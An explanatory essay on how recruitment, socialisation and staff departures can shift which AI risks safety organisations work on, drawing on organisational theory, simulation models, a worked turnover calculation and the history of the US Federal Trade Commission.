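# How hiring and staff turnover change what AI safety organisations work on

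## Official goals, actual priorities, and how staffing can change them

AI safety organisations study how artificial intelligence could do harm and try to prevent it. Some are teams inside frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Others are government bodies or charities. They recruit from a few older professions, including cybersecurity, machine-learning engineering, biosecurity, intelligence and public policy. Their stated missions tend to be broad enough to stay the same when the work changes. The risks that staff spend time on do change, and changes in staff may be one reason.

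Britain's AI Security Institute has a mission broad enough to cover different priorities. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 ministers renamed it, directed it towards threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and said it would not focus on bias or free speech. Its website gives its goal as helping to make advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial", which would have described the earlier programme just as well. The work it features includes a comparison of how well different models can carry out cyberattacks, but a different staff could study discrimination in hiring software under the same goal. Ministers ordered the 2025 shift, and whether the institute's hiring contributed to it is a separate question.

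### Official and operative goals

In *The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations* (1961), the sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished an organisation's official goals from its operative goals. Official goals are the general purposes stated in its charter, annual reports and public statements. Perrow called them "purposely vague and general". They leave out the many decisions between alternative ways of reaching a goal, and which goal comes first when there are several. Operative goals are the ends that the organisation's working policies serve. Perrow wrote that they show "what the organization actually is trying to do".

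Vague official goals can be useful because few people object to them. UNC's *SOCI110 Module 2*, a set of university course notes, lists legitimacy as the main purpose of official goals, while operative goals guide decisions and supply the criteria for judging performance. Kerr (1975), writing about reward systems that encourage the wrong behaviour, gives "All Americans are entitled to health care" as an example of a goal that offends nobody. People start to object when someone specifies where the money will come from and which other goals will go without. Similarly, almost everyone agrees that AI should be safe, but they disagree when a manager has to decide what forty engineers will work on.

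Perrow also proposed an explanation of where operative goals come from. Every organisation has to raise capital, win public acceptance, assemble skills and coordinate its members. Its technology and stage of growth determine which task is critical at a given time. The group that can handle that task gains power, and the distribution of power sets the range of goals the organisation will pursue. The dominant group's choices then reflect the demands of the task, the personal ends its members use the organisation for, and what Perrow described as "distinctive perspectives based upon their training, career lines, and areas of competence". The idea that staffing can change priorities comes from that last remark. Because it concerns people with power, headcount alone is a poor guide to how much priorities will change, and one new head of research may change them far more than fifty junior recruits.

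Perrow's main illustration was the voluntary (private, non-profit) general hospital. Eakin-Hoffmann (1979), in *Democratization of the Boards of Directors of Anglophone Hospitals in Quebec*, summarises the history as Perrow told it in a later case study. At first, the main difficulty was paying for buildings, and the trustees ran the hospital. As medicine improved, treatment and research became the main concern, and physicians became more powerful than the trustees. Later the hospital became so large and complicated that running it required its own skills, and professional administrators gained power. Elling, in *The Shifting Power Structure in Health*, illustrates the scale of that last change with the records of two heart patients at one hospital. The 1908 record filled two and a half pages and drew on three professionals, while the 1938 record filled 29 pages and drew on 32. The new administrators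 had studied management, personnel relations and organisation theory, whereas physicians' education centred on biology and the individual case.

Hospital managers may look first to the finances and clinicians to the safety of care, as *Dual Agency in Hospitals* observes. Even people who sincerely accept an official goal can interpret it in terms of the work they already know. *How do hospital goals resonate with leaders, clinicians, managers* reports that clinicians and managers at one hospital described its aims for involving patients through tasks they already had, such as accreditation and clinical care.

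One weakness of the hospital history as evidence for the influence of staffing is that money and technology changed first. Physicians gained power because medicine had begun to work. Eakin-Hoffmann thinks that the most important influences on hospital power lie outside the hospital. By 1971 Quebec's provincial government paid essentially the whole operating budget, and no major building project could go ahead without a ministry's approval. That year the province also passed Bill 65, which replaced the boards of all health and social service institutions with boards meant to represent the community and the staff. Before the law, people from business, finance and professions such as law held almost three quarters of the seats at English-speaking hospitals. Afterwards the old elite kept considerable control, although the new boards lacked the shared background and trust that had shaped their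 predecessors' work.

### Four steps from hiring to priorities

Staffing could change an organisation's operative goals through who applies, who is hired, how newcomers adopt their colleagues' views, and who leaves. For example, a safety team whose founders worry mostly about AI systems escaping human control might now need people to test whether a model can write malicious software.

A job advertisement for work that resembles security engineering will attract security engineers. Pay also affects who applies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the UK institute has drawn strong technical people into government despite paying less than the private sector. Those recruits presumably care about something besides money, and their other motives may affect which problems they choose.

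The next step is selection, where interviewers most easily recognise the kind of ability they have themselves. Selection may matter a lot in expert work. Scott (1982), in *Managing Professional Work*, found that hospitals controlled physicians mainly by choosing them on training and past performance and by auditing records afterwards, with little control during the work itself. Managers of AI risk research often cannot specify the task in advance either, so whom they hire partly determines which problems get worked on.

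Socialisation, the process by which newcomers absorb the habits and views of the place they join, can stop new staff from changing an organisation's priorities. If it is strong, the security engineers will come to share the founders' worries and the change in staff will not change the work. Perrow, as quoted on the site Quotewise, says that once a programme embodies a definition, "the opinions of personnel who remain at the institution become congruent with it." Because this describes only those who "remain", opinions may converge because dissenters leave as well as because people change their minds. Socialisation also starts before the job does. Scott describes the long professional training in which people internalise standards, and mid-career recruits bring those standards with them. New staff can also influence existing staff, so founders who spend their days with security engineers may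 start to think like them.

Departures can also change an organisation's priorities. People who fit badly tend to leave, and so do people with better offers. When the person who argued for a line of work resigns, the work may stop without anyone deciding to end it.

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed the attraction-selection-attrition (ASA) theory in *The People Make the Place* in 1987. He argued that application, selection and departure bring together people with similar personalities, values and interests, and that these people shape the organisation's structure and climate. AURA Lab's *Attraction-Selection-Attrition Framework* gives the example of a start-up founded by risk-loving engineers. More such engineers apply, they interview well because they sound like the team, and cautious recruits leave within a year. Five years later, the company needs careful operators and cannot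 recruit them.

On its own, this theory predicts that an organisation will stay much as its founders made it. Priorities can change only if the cycle is disturbed by growth so fast that the original pool of candidates runs out, a change in who selects new staff, or a group resignation. Suppose 15 members of a team of 20 put loss of control first, and the team grows by hiring 40 more people, of whom 10 agree with them. The share falls from 75 per cent to 42 per cent, even though nobody has left or changed their mind. If the newcomers then sit on the hiring panels, the same cycle will maintain the new priorities. How strong the cycle is in practice has to be judged from tests of ASA and models of turnover.

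### Three kinds of risk, and who notices them

Three broad kinds of risk compete for attention in AI safety. Misuse risk is the risk that people will use AI to cause harm, for example in cyberattacks or in making biological weapons. Loss-of-control risk is the risk that AI systems will cause harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend, without people being able to correct them. Societal harms, such as discrimination, disinformation or emotional dependence on a chatbot, can occur without an attacker or a loss of control.

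Categories of risk overlap. An AI agent that breaks into a company's network is a case of misuse if a criminal sent it, and of loss of control if it went against its developers' intentions. The UK institute also features a large study of how conversational AI persuades people, which matters equally to someone worried about hostile propaganda and someone worried about how ordinary chatbots affect public opinion. Staff members' professions may therefore influence both which tests an organisation runs and which risks they think the results concern.

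The table shows what one would expect from the daily practice of each adjacent field (a profession that AI safety organisations recruit from).

| Adjacent field | What its members practise | Risk they are likely to put first |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Finding flaws before an attacker does | Misuse |
| Biosecurity | Keeping dangerous pathogens and methods from people who would use them | Misuse |
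| Intelligence | Judging the abilities and intentions of hostile states and groups | Misuse |
| Machine-learning engineering | Measuring and correcting what a model does | Loss of control, for those who have worked on making models follow human intentions; for others, everyday reliability |
| Public policy, law and social science | Tracing effects on groups, rights and institutions | Societal harms |

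These are guesses about tendencies, and there will be individual exceptions. Security engineers, for instance, also guard against insiders who abuse trusted access, and some readily think of an AI system as such an insider.

The hypothesis is that when the mix of professions among people with authority changes, the work shifts towards the risks familiar from the newcomers' training, while the official goals stay the same. This could easily be wrong, because socialisation may erase these professional differences, or managers may choose the priorities and hire to match.

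### Signs of operative goals

Testing the hypothesis requires some way to see operative goals from outside, and one way is to look at which parts of a manager's work are closely monitored. *Repositioning the boundaries between public and private healthcare providers*, a study of English health care, found that these differed between public, charitable and commercial providers, although all professed similar broad aims about benefiting patients and staff. Hospital directors at the commercial firm had a monthly telephone review that covered quality, patient experience and finance, but an operations manager explained that it was meeting their financial targets that gave sites a lot of freedom to invest.

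The most direct sign of an AI safety organisation's actual priorities is how its staff spend their time, which outsiders can seldom measure. Computing budgets are nearly as good, particularly inside a company, where safety researchers need the same scarce chips as the teams building products. Published evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, are easy to count, but the count understates work on misuse because findings about weapons or software flaws often stay secret. Job advertisements are dated and describe work that has not yet produced results, so they help establish the order in which changes happened.

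The test results that can block a release are probably the hardest sign of a company's priorities to fake. If a bad result on a biological-weapons test can delay a product and a bad result on emotional dependence cannot, the company has ranked the first risk above the second and accepted possible delays as a result. This sign is less useful for government bodies. The UK institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. For the institute, the nearest equivalent may be which tests its staff insist on when they have little time with a new model.

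### Rival explanations

OpenStax's *Goals or Outcome Statements* describes two views of how organisations form goals. In the first, managers balance the organisation's needs against outside pressures. In the second, individuals and coalitions within the organisation bargain until a goal emerges. Hiring and turnover fit mostly within the second view because they change who bargains. The main competing explanations for a change in goals are outside pressures.

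Apart from staffing, the simplest explanation for a change in priorities is that a minister or chief executive announced new ones and the staff followed, as in the British change of 2025. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) announced protective measures in the joint names of several bodies, including the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. An institute with that place in government would probably do a good deal of security work whoever it employed.

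Law can have the same effect by requiring certain tests or reports, or by withholding powers. Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute is treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. New legal duties would redirect its staff whatever their backgrounds. The effect of funding is harder to separate from that of hiring, because the money often pays for new staff. A charity that wins a biosecurity grant will hire biologists and publish on biology, and the grant explains both the hiring and the publications.

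New evidence about the risks is the remaining alternative explanation for a change in priorities. The AI Security Institute reports that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, match the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The narrowing gap is a good reason to spend more time on cyberattacks, whatever the staff's training. But the evidence an organisation has also depends partly on its staff. The institute could measure the gap because it employed people who knew how to, and an organisation without such people might have learned of the danger later, or learned of a different one.

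Four questions help to tell these causes apart in a particular organisation:

1. Who came and who went, from which professions, and into or out of which posts?
2. What changed in the work, judged by staff time, computing, evaluations, job advertisements and release decisions?
3. Which change came first?
4. Would an order, a law, a change in funding or new evidence have been enough to produce the same shift with the old staff?

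The order of events is weak evidence of whether new staff changed an organisation's priorities. Suppose a director decides in January to work on cyberattacks, advertises in March, hires security specialists in June and publishes security papers in December. An outsider who sees only the hires and the papers might conclude that the specialists changed the agenda, when the director's decision led to both. Departures can also be mistaken for the cause of a change, since researchers often resign because priorities have already shifted. Their leaving may then reinforce the shift by removing people who would have argued for reversing it.

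Comparing similar organisations is the best way to tell whether staffing or outside causes changed an organisation's priorities. If outside causes are sufficient, two organisations with different recruits but the same laws, similar funding and the same evidence should change in similar ways. If each moves towards what its own recruits know, staffing becomes the better explanation. Such pairs are rare, and AI safety organisations are few and young. In many cases the most likely finding is a mixture, in which an order or a grant sets the direction and existing staff determine how far the work goes and what other work is dropped.

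## What tests and models of hiring and turnover show

Many researchers have used Schneider's ASA theory, but few have tested it. Van Iddekinge, Harrison and colleagues (2025), in *Do the People Make the Place?*, reviewed more than 6,000 articles that cited the theory. They found 321 studies that based hypotheses on it, of which 77 tested some part of it. Only one published study had directly tested the central claim, that attraction, selection and attrition make the members of an organisation more alike. Most of the research dealt with individuals, teams or occupations, although the theory is about whole organisations.

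The best-known tests also measured personality, which differs from opinions about which AI risks matter most. They are still worth reviewing, because some of the steps from hiring to priorities have much more evidence than others.

### Similarity within organisations

Schneider, Smith and colleagues (1998), in *Personality and organizations*, compared the personalities of about 13,000 managers from 142 organisations across American industry. They used multivariate analysis of variance, which tests whether groups differ on several measures at once by more than chance would produce. The managers' personalities differed between organisations. In a second analysis, which grouped the organisations by industry, personalities differed both between industries and between organisations within an industry. Managers at one bank, for example, would tend to resemble bankers in general, and to resemble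 each other a little more.

This does not show that ASA made managers within each organisation alike. The method looks for differences between organisations, which can be large even when the people within each one vary widely. Suppose managers' scores for caution range from 20 to 60 at one firm and from 40 to 80 at another. The averages differ, yet both firms employ a wide range of people, and that range may be as wide as when they opened. With 13,000 managers, even small differences between averages will be statistically significant. Oh, Han and colleagues (2018) raise this objection to a line of earlier research in *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* They add that the earlier researchers took their measurements at a single point in time, whereas ASA describes a process that takes years.

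Similarity may also have other causes. Schneider and colleagues wrote that both ASA and research on socialisation predict it, so finding similarity does not favour one explanation over the other. *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, 2025) describes how people move towards work that suits their personalities, and how the work then changes them.

Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, point out that personality is correlated with choice of occupation. A firm that needs a lot of accountants may therefore end up with similar personalities even if nobody there preferred similar colleagues. They also imagine a study in which business units with more varied personalities turn out to be less cohesive. The cause might be occupational groups competing for money and status, but researchers who had not recorded occupations would attribute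 the result to personality. For AI safety organisations, the question is what a security engineer or a biologist brings to the work, so studies need to measure occupation, which most ASA research would pick up only by accident.

Oh and colleagues measured several samples repeatedly, using more than one personality questionnaire. People within organisations became more alike over time, and organisations became more different from one another, though both effects varied in strength. Selection contributed most to the growing similarity within organisations, while attraction contributed most to the differences between them. People converged more on extraversion than on other traits.

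If the same holds for professional outlook, the make-up of a hiring panel would affect a safety team's uniformity more than resignations would. Whether it holds is very uncertain, because an interviewer can notice extraversion in ten minutes but may never ask how likely a candidate thinks a loss of control is. Technical interviews do, however, quickly reveal a candidate's profession.

Government workforces can also become uniform for other reasons. Seidemann and Weissmueller (2022), in *Conceptual Foundations of Workforce Homogeneity in the Public Sector*, reviewed research on public employees and attributed their similarity to self-selection, personnel policies and socialisation. Personnel policies can make staff more alike even if interviewers have no preference for a particular kind of candidate. For example, requiring staff to hold a security clearance would narrow the field before the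 first interview.

### An experiment on attraction

Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1988), in *Do People Make the Place?*, tested the attraction step on its own. Their 211 subjects were students, mostly in their final year, and many were already looking for jobs through campus recruiters. The students first completed a questionnaire that measured fourteen needs, including achievement, affiliation (close and cooperative contact with others) and order. They then watched two videos of about five minutes each, in which an applicant questioned a recruiter about an employer. One employer tied pay and promotion to individual performance. The other moved people between jobs, offered long-term employment and shared profits. Each student then had to choose between imaginary job offers from the two employers.

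Of the 211 students, 116 chose the individualist employer and 95 chose the other. If people choose employers who suit them, students with a high need for achievement should have preferred the individualist one, but they did so only slightly. Those who chose it averaged 56.1 on that need, against 53.9 for the rest, a gap that chance would produce about eight times in a hundred. The need for affiliation, which should have drawn people to the other employer, was almost identical in the two groups. Bretz and colleagues then used all fourteen needs to predict each student's choice and got 60 per cent right. That was within the range of chance, and guessing "individualist" every time would have got 55 per cent right. Scores varied by similar amounts in both groups, so neither employer attracted a narrower range of people than the other.

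Bretz and colleagues acknowledge that most of the students had never held a full-time job and may not have known what either workplace would be like. The videos also mainly described how the employers rewarded people, so students who cared about an employer's purpose had no information about it.

Each video began partway through the interview so that nobody mentioned a particular job and the students could imagine one in their own field. Bretz and colleagues wanted to exclude the effect of occupation, because earlier research had already shown that certain kinds of people prefer certain occupations. But security work at an AI safety organisation attracts people through their occupation. The experiment gives a reason to doubt that applicants sort themselves finely by personality, but it did not test whether they sort themselves by profession, which seems much more likely.

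### Why people leave

ASA theory attributes departures to misfit, but turnover research has identified many other causes. *One Hundred Years of Employee Turnover Theory and Research*, by Hom, Lee and colleagues, describes how early models focused on dissatisfaction and the availability of other jobs. Later researchers added family ties, which can keep someone in a poor job or take them out of a good one, and "shocks", critical events that start a person thinking about leaving. People who leave after a shock tend to go faster than people who are merely dissatisfied, and some follow a plan they already had. Departures can also lead colleagues to leave.

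A researcher might leave a safety team over a disputed product release, for twice the salary elsewhere, or because a partner has found work in another city. Departures directly change the balance of opinion on the team only if they are more common among people who hold one view. If departures are unrelated to opinion, their effect depends on who fills the vacancies. A disputed release could well drive out mainly people who share a view, and several could leave at once if resignations spread.

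Hom and colleagues also cite estimates that hiring and replacing an employee costs 90 to 200 per cent of annual salary. At that price, a manager who loses the only two people working on a problem may decide not to rebuild the group.

### Similarity and performance

According to Bretz and colleagues' summary, Schneider argued that an organisation whose members share the same background and outlook becomes less able to respond to threats and opportunities, so it stagnates and eventually declines. But several of the studies that Van Iddekinge and colleagues reviewed found that homogeneity was associated with better performance.

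One likely reason is that similar people find it easier to work together. Jackson and Chung report clear evidence that diversity at work can increase conflict, weaken cohesion and raise turnover. They also report evidence linking diversity to more innovation, better strategic decisions and better performance. Causation could also run the other way, since a successful organisation receives more applications and can be choosier about fit.

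For a safety organisation, much depends on what counts as performance. A team of people who all worry about biological weapons may produce excellent tests for biological weapons, on time and with few arguments, but those results wouldn't show whether the team had overlooked a different danger. The finding helps explain why managers may keep hiring similar people even when they know the theory's warning, because the benefits appear within months and the drawbacks may take years to appear, if they ever do.

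### Professional background and the problems people notice

Hiring that changes the mix of professions will shift priorities only if people from different professions pick out different problems. Dearborn and Simon tested this in *Selective Perception* (1958) by having 23 executives from one large manufacturing company read the same long case about a steel firm. Before any discussion, each executive wrote down the firm's most important problem, meaning the one a new president should deal with first. Five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with only five of the other 17.

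The result fits common experience and has been quoted for decades, but it depends on very few people. If one sales executive had answered differently, the gap would have been small enough to arise easily by chance. The study also cannot separate the effects of working in sales from the effects of whatever led those executives into sales. This matters less for hiring, because a recruit brings both.

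Later studies gave conflicting results. In *Selectivity and selective perception* (1988), Walsh recorded managers' entire work histories, not just their current departments, and measured their belief structures, the sets of ideas through which they understood business problems. He then gave them a loosely defined decision to work on. The managers did not behave like narrow specialists, or in Walsh's words, "simple-minded information processors". In *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception* (1995), Waller, Huber and Glick studied top executives in the field. They found that experience in a functional area, such as finance or production, had no effect on which changes the executives perceived outside their organisations. The finding does not cover changes inside the organisations.

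Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997), in *The selective perception of managers revisited*, repeated both Dearborn and Simon's study and Walsh's, and concluded that the two had produced different results because their procedures differed. Managers perceived a broader set of problems when the researchers encouraged them to name more. Walsh and others had thought that experience influenced perception through belief structures, but Beyer and colleagues found no sign of this. Most of the links they did find between experience in an area and what managers perceived were negative. A professional background may therefore affect perception more by making people overlook some problems outside their field than by making them notice problems within it.

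The difference in procedures is probably the most useful part of this research for AI safety. A team that has a month to list every way a model could cause harm is like the managers who were encouraged to name more problems, so its members' backgrounds may hardly show in the list. A team that has a new model for five days and must decide what to test first is more like Dearborn and Simon's executives. If so, professional background should show less in an organisation's published surveys of risk than in what it does when time or computing is short. This is an extrapolation, because no one in these studies was assessing AI.

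### Harrison and Carroll's simulation

Researchers can seldom watch one organisation long enough to see hiring, socialisation and turnover act together, but they can simulate the process. In *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, Harrison and Carroll (2021) develop a model with these three components, which they first published in 1991. Users of the model can vary factors including growth rates and the selectiveness of hiring (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2006).

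Each simulated employee has a score for how fully they share the culture that managers want. The average and spread of these scores describe the organisation's culture at a given moment. As the simulation runs, people join, change and leave.

New recruits have not yet absorbed the organisation's culture. How much this matters depends on how selective managers are. If they accept only applicants who already fit, recruits start with high scores for cultural fit and the average barely changes. If they need people quickly, or select on technical skill alone, recruits' scores are close to those of the applicant pool. An organisation may also hire novices on purpose and rely on training them.

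Departures can raise or lower the average score. They strengthen the culture when people with low scores are the likeliest to leave, as in ASA, and weaken it when long-serving people with high scores leave. Either way they create vacancies, so high turnover also means a lot of hiring.

A growing organisation hires more people than it needs to replace leavers. This raises the proportion of recent recruits, which lowers the average score and makes scores more varied. A shrinking organisation takes in few newcomers, and its remaining staff have had longer to absorb its ways.

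Socialisation raises scores towards the level managers want, but colleagues also influence one another. A newcomer who joins alongside nine other recruits picks up less of the established culture than one who joins nine long-serving staff, because most of the people they meet know as little about it as they do. The effect of socialisation also fades, so an intensive first month may make little difference two years later unless managers and colleagues keep reinforcing it.

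Harrison and Carroll conclude that demographic processes (entry, exit and growth) are central to shaping culture, and that studying socialisation alone would miss some surprising results. For example, in *Come together* they applied the model to mergers and found that growth slowed the integration of the two companies' cultures, while shrinkage sped it up. Integration was also quicker when the acquiring company was large relative to the one it bought. An AI team that triples in two years is in some ways like a small company that has absorbed a larger one, so its founders' outlook will probably spread slowly, even if every newcomer is willing to learn.

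The simulation shows what follows from its assumptions, but cannot establish what happened in an actual organisation. It also reduces culture to a single score, measured against what managers want. If managers change their minds about which risk comes first, staff who keep the old priority will appear to fit badly, even though they have not changed.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how much hiring and departures can each change a team's priorities. A safety team has 30 members, and 80 per cent of them put loss of control first. The team grows to 60 people in one year and 100 in the next. Only 30 per cent of its recruits share that priority. Each year, 25 per cent of the people who hold it leave, perhaps because other safety organisations want to hire them, and 10 per cent of everyone else leaves.

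At the start, 24 of the 30 staff put loss of control first. During the first year six of the 24 leave, so 18 remain, along with an average of 5.4 of the others. To reach 60 the team must hire 36.6 people, of whom about 11 share the priority. That makes 29 out of 60, or 48 per cent. The same calculation for the second year gives about 37 out of 100.

The general formula uses the following symbols:

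- N is the size of the team at the start of the year, and M its size at the end.
- H is the number of people who hold the priority at the start.
- a is the proportion of holders who leave, and b the proportion of the others who leave.
- r is the proportion of recruits who hold the priority.
- p is the proportion of non-holders whom colleagues persuade at the end of the year.

The number of recruits is

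R = M − (1 − a)H − (1 − b)(N − H)

The number of holders before any persuasion is

K = (1 − a)H + rR

and the share who hold the priority at the end of the year is

share = [K + p(M − K)] / M

In the basic case nobody changes their mind, so p is zero and the share is K divided by M. The table gives the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Share after one year | Share after two years |
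|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 48% | 37% |
| Nobody leaves | 55% | 45% |
| Everyone leaves at the same rate, 10% a year | 53% | 42% |
| The team stays at 30 people | 67% | 56% |
| 80% of recruits hold the priority | 79% | 78% |
| 50% of recruits hold the priority | 61% | 53% |
| Colleagues persuade 20% of non-holders each year | 59% | 53% |

Hiring causes most of the fall in the share. With no departures, the share still falls by 35 percentage points, compared with 43 in the basic case. If recruits had the same outlook as the original team, the high rate of departures among holders would lower the share by only two points. Growth increases the effect of hiring, since half of the 100 people at the end of the second year have been there for less than a year.

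Persuasion slows the fall but does not prevent it. Converting a fifth of the doubters each year has about the same effect as raising the proportion of suitable recruits from 30 to 50 per cent. To keep the share at 80 per cent by persuasion alone, the team would have to convert about three in five doubters each year while half or more of its members were new.

An outside observer would probably notice this team's departures first, because the loss of well-known founders is more newsworthy than 37 routine hires. The observer could then attribute the whole change to the resignations, even though most of it came from recruitment.

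The arithmetic gives all staff equal weight, however much influence they have. If the original members held the senior posts, they could still set the agenda as 37 per cent of the staff. In the example, the recruits' outlook also stays the same, even if newcomers take over the interviews.

### Turnover and learning in March's model

Harrison and Carroll's model measures how well people fit a culture, not whether the culture's beliefs are true. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) simulates an organisation whose beliefs can be right or wrong. In March's model, new staff can improve the organisation's understanding even when they know less than the people they replace.

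March described the world as 30 facts, each with two possible values. Each of an organisation's 50 members had a belief, or no belief, about every fact. The organisation also had a "code", the beliefs contained in its procedures, norms and rules. At the start, the code contained no beliefs and the members' beliefs were random. In every period, members who disagreed with the code about a fact adopted its belief with a fixed probability, which represented the strength of socialisation. The code also moved towards the majority view among members who were right about more facts than it was. Nobody could observe the world directly. March ran the simulation 80 times for each set of conditions.

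In every version with fixed membership, the members' beliefs eventually all matched the code, and learning stopped. Some of those shared beliefs were false. When members adopted the code quickly, this happened sooner and the organisation ended up with less knowledge, because the code could learn only from people whose beliefs differed from it. The organisation learned most when members were slow to adopt the code and the code was quick to learn from them.

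March then let each member leave with a fixed probability in each period, and replaced leavers with recruits whose beliefs were random. Where socialisation was slow, turnover made the code less accurate, because people left before the organisation had used what they knew. Where socialisation was fast, moderate turnover made the code more accurate. Recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but the code already contained most of what long-serving members knew, while a newcomer was occasionally right about something that everyone else had wrong.

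Turnover mattered even more when March gave each fact a two per cent chance of reversing in every period. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose at first, then fell to the level of chance, because members who all agreed had no way to find out that the facts had changed. When ten per cent of members left in each period, the code stayed moderately accurate. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which adds more features of real organisations to the model, also found that low turnover helps and offsets the harm of strong socialisation.

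When security engineers join a team of loss-of-control researchers and the team's work shifts, the shift may be a correction. The founders could have underrated cyberattacks from the start, or their view could have been right five years earlier and wrong now. A change in priorities that follows a change in staff is therefore not, on its own, evidence that an organisation's priorities have got worse.

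The benefit of turnover depends on who the recruits are. In the simulation, recruits' beliefs were unrelated to the organisation's code, and March notes that turnover would be much less useful if organisations chose recruits whose beliefs were closer to it. ASA predicts that organisations choose such people. If they do, a safety team could replace a quarter of its staff every year and learn very little from doing so.

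A harder problem is that March's code is updated only from members whose beliefs are more accurate than the code. His simulation can identify them because March specified the facts in advance. A research director choosing between a colleague worried about loss of control and another worried about cyberattacks has no such measure of accuracy, particularly for harms that have not happened yet. If the director listens to the most senior person, the most confident person or the largest group, turnover will still change the organisation's beliefs, but it may make them less accurate.

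## Lawyers and economists at the US Federal Trade Commission

Lawyers and economists at the US Federal Trade Commission disagreed for decades about which cases to bring under much the same laws. The commission, which Congress created in 1914, protects consumers from deceptive selling and enforces competition law, which restricts monopolies, agreements between rivals and mergers that would weaken competition. It traditionally left most price-fixing cartels to the Department of Justice, because the department enforces most of the same competition rules and can also bring criminal charges.

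The commission must choose which cases to bring because its powers cover much of the economy and its staff is small. In 1975 its Bureau of Competition had 170 attorneys. They could bring many conduct cases, each about a particular practice, or a small number of structural cases, which challenge the dominance of one or a few firms over an industry and can end in a break-up.

Until the late 1960s the commission mostly brought conduct cases, especially under the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, which forbids some kinds of price discrimination, such as giving a supermarket chain a discount that the corner shop cannot get. Pitofsky reports in *Agency Structure, Case Selection, and Public Policy* (1981) that charges under the Act made up about 89 per cent of the commission's competition cases in 1960–64, 57 per cent in 1965–69 and 6 per cent in 1975–79. The Act was still in force, so the commission's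 operative goals had changed without a change in its official ones.

### What each profession wanted

In *Regulatory Bureaucracy* (1980), Katzmann studied how the commission's internal organisation affected its choice of cases. Pitofsky's article, written while he was a commissioner, reviews the book. In Katzmann's account, lawyers leaned towards prosecution because their careers seemed to depend on trial experience. Many planned to move to private practice, and a simple case that reached trial quickly gave them trial experience to show a law firm. A structural case might keep them reading company documents for years.

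Economists were more confident than the lawyers that markets would correct themselves, and they disliked cases that protected small firms from more efficient competitors. They wanted evidence that winning a case would change something before they supported it, so they often opposed the lawyers' proposals. But they could also be more ambitious than the lawyers. If the agency was going to litigate, they preferred structural cases, because stopping one practice would leave a dominant firm as dominant as before. Katzmann thought that they had career motives too, since their professional standing depended on a reputation for opposing unwarranted interference in markets.

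Lawyers and economists also looked for different evidence. Under the older approach, which Katzmann called "reactive", investigations began with letters of complaint, often from a business that had lost out to a rival and often forwarded by a member of Congress. Lawyers then looked for proof that a particular firm had broken a particular rule. Courts treated some practices as illegal whatever their effects, so in those cases lawyers only had to prove what the firm had done. In the discount example, a lawyer would want the supplier's invoices, while an economist would ask whether shoppers would pay more if the discount ended.

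Economists tended to start by examining whole industries for high concentration, high profits and barriers that kept new firms out. Pautler (2015), who worked in the bureau as an economist and manager from 1978 to 2014, describes in *A History of the FTC's Bureau of Economics* how the commission made 460 large companies report separate accounts for each line of business, because company-wide profits could hide a monopoly in one product. In a case against the makers of breakfast cereals, economists argued that the companies had filled the market with so many brands that newcomers had no room. Their evidence included persistently high profits and heavy advertising, and much of the litigation was about how to calculate profit correctly.

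Economists had two jobs, which sometimes conflicted. They helped lawyers build cases, and they separately advised the commissioners on whether to bring them. Pitofsky valued the second job because it let the commissioners hear the economists' objections, whereas staff in most agencies settle their disagreements before senior officials hear of them.

Pitofsky doubted that career plans explained why lawyers and economists disagreed about litigation. Many economists left for consulting firms, where litigation experience was increasingly valuable. If both professions stood to gain from litigation, their disagreement probably had more to do with their training than with their next jobs.

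James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) offers a way to combine the two explanations. Wilson defined professionals in government as employees who get a significant part of their rewards from fellow practitioners outside the agency, and used the commission's lawyers and economists as an example. Those rewards include respect as well as job offers. According to an essay in Law & Liberty, Wilson thought officials were motivated more by camaraderie, professional respect, agency norms and a wish to stay out of trouble than by self-interest. An economist who expected to stay at the commission for life could still dread defending a weak case to other economists.

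### Short tenure and short cases

Katzmann found that only 20 of the 170 attorneys in the Bureau of Competition in 1975 had been there before 1970. The average length of service can't be calculated from this, because the commission was also growing. If the bureau had stayed the same size for those five years, about 35 per cent of its attorneys would have had to leave each year. If it had doubled in size, about 25 per cent would have had to leave each year. The lower figure is more plausible, since the antitrust budget at least doubled during the decade.

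At an annual turnover rate of 25 per cent, an attorney who opens a case has a 56 per cent chance of still being there after two years and a 10 per cent chance after eight. Even lawyers with no preference for small cases would therefore finish few large ones. When an attorney leaves, the replacement also needs months to learn the documents and witnesses. Managers who expect this have reason to avoid long projects and to approve some quick ones in the hope of keeping good young lawyers.

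Yet in the 1970s, as the new attorneys arrived, the commission took on longer cases. In 1973 it began a case against the eight largest oil companies. The case used 12 to 14 per cent of the commission's antitrust budget each year and was still at an early stage when Katzmann wrote. According to Pitofsky, senior officials planned such cases, because nobody could expect lawyers fresh from law school to develop them. He also thought that slow cases damaged morale and drove lawyers out, as did poor pay and support. Long cases were therefore partly a cause of short tenure. Short tenure seems to explain the commission's choice of cases less well than it explains why the long ones went badly. Inexperienced government lawyers kept facing experienced defence lawyers, and sometimes lost cases that Pitofsky considered legitimate.

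### How economists gained influence

In the 1950s, economists had little say in antitrust cases. A reorganisation in 1955 put the economists who worked on these cases under the lawyers, and several of the lawyers in charge saw little use for economic analysis. The commission reunited its economists in a separate bureau in 1961, but for the rest of the decade they had little influence outside mergers.

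In 1969 a commission of the American Bar Association and a group of law students working with the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader both criticised the agency's record, which forced a wider reform. A new chairman, Caspar Weinberger, reportedly dismissed 18 of the 31 most senior staff and changed the criteria for choosing cases. By the mid-1970s economists also had some influence over non-merger cases, through a committee that evaluated proposals.

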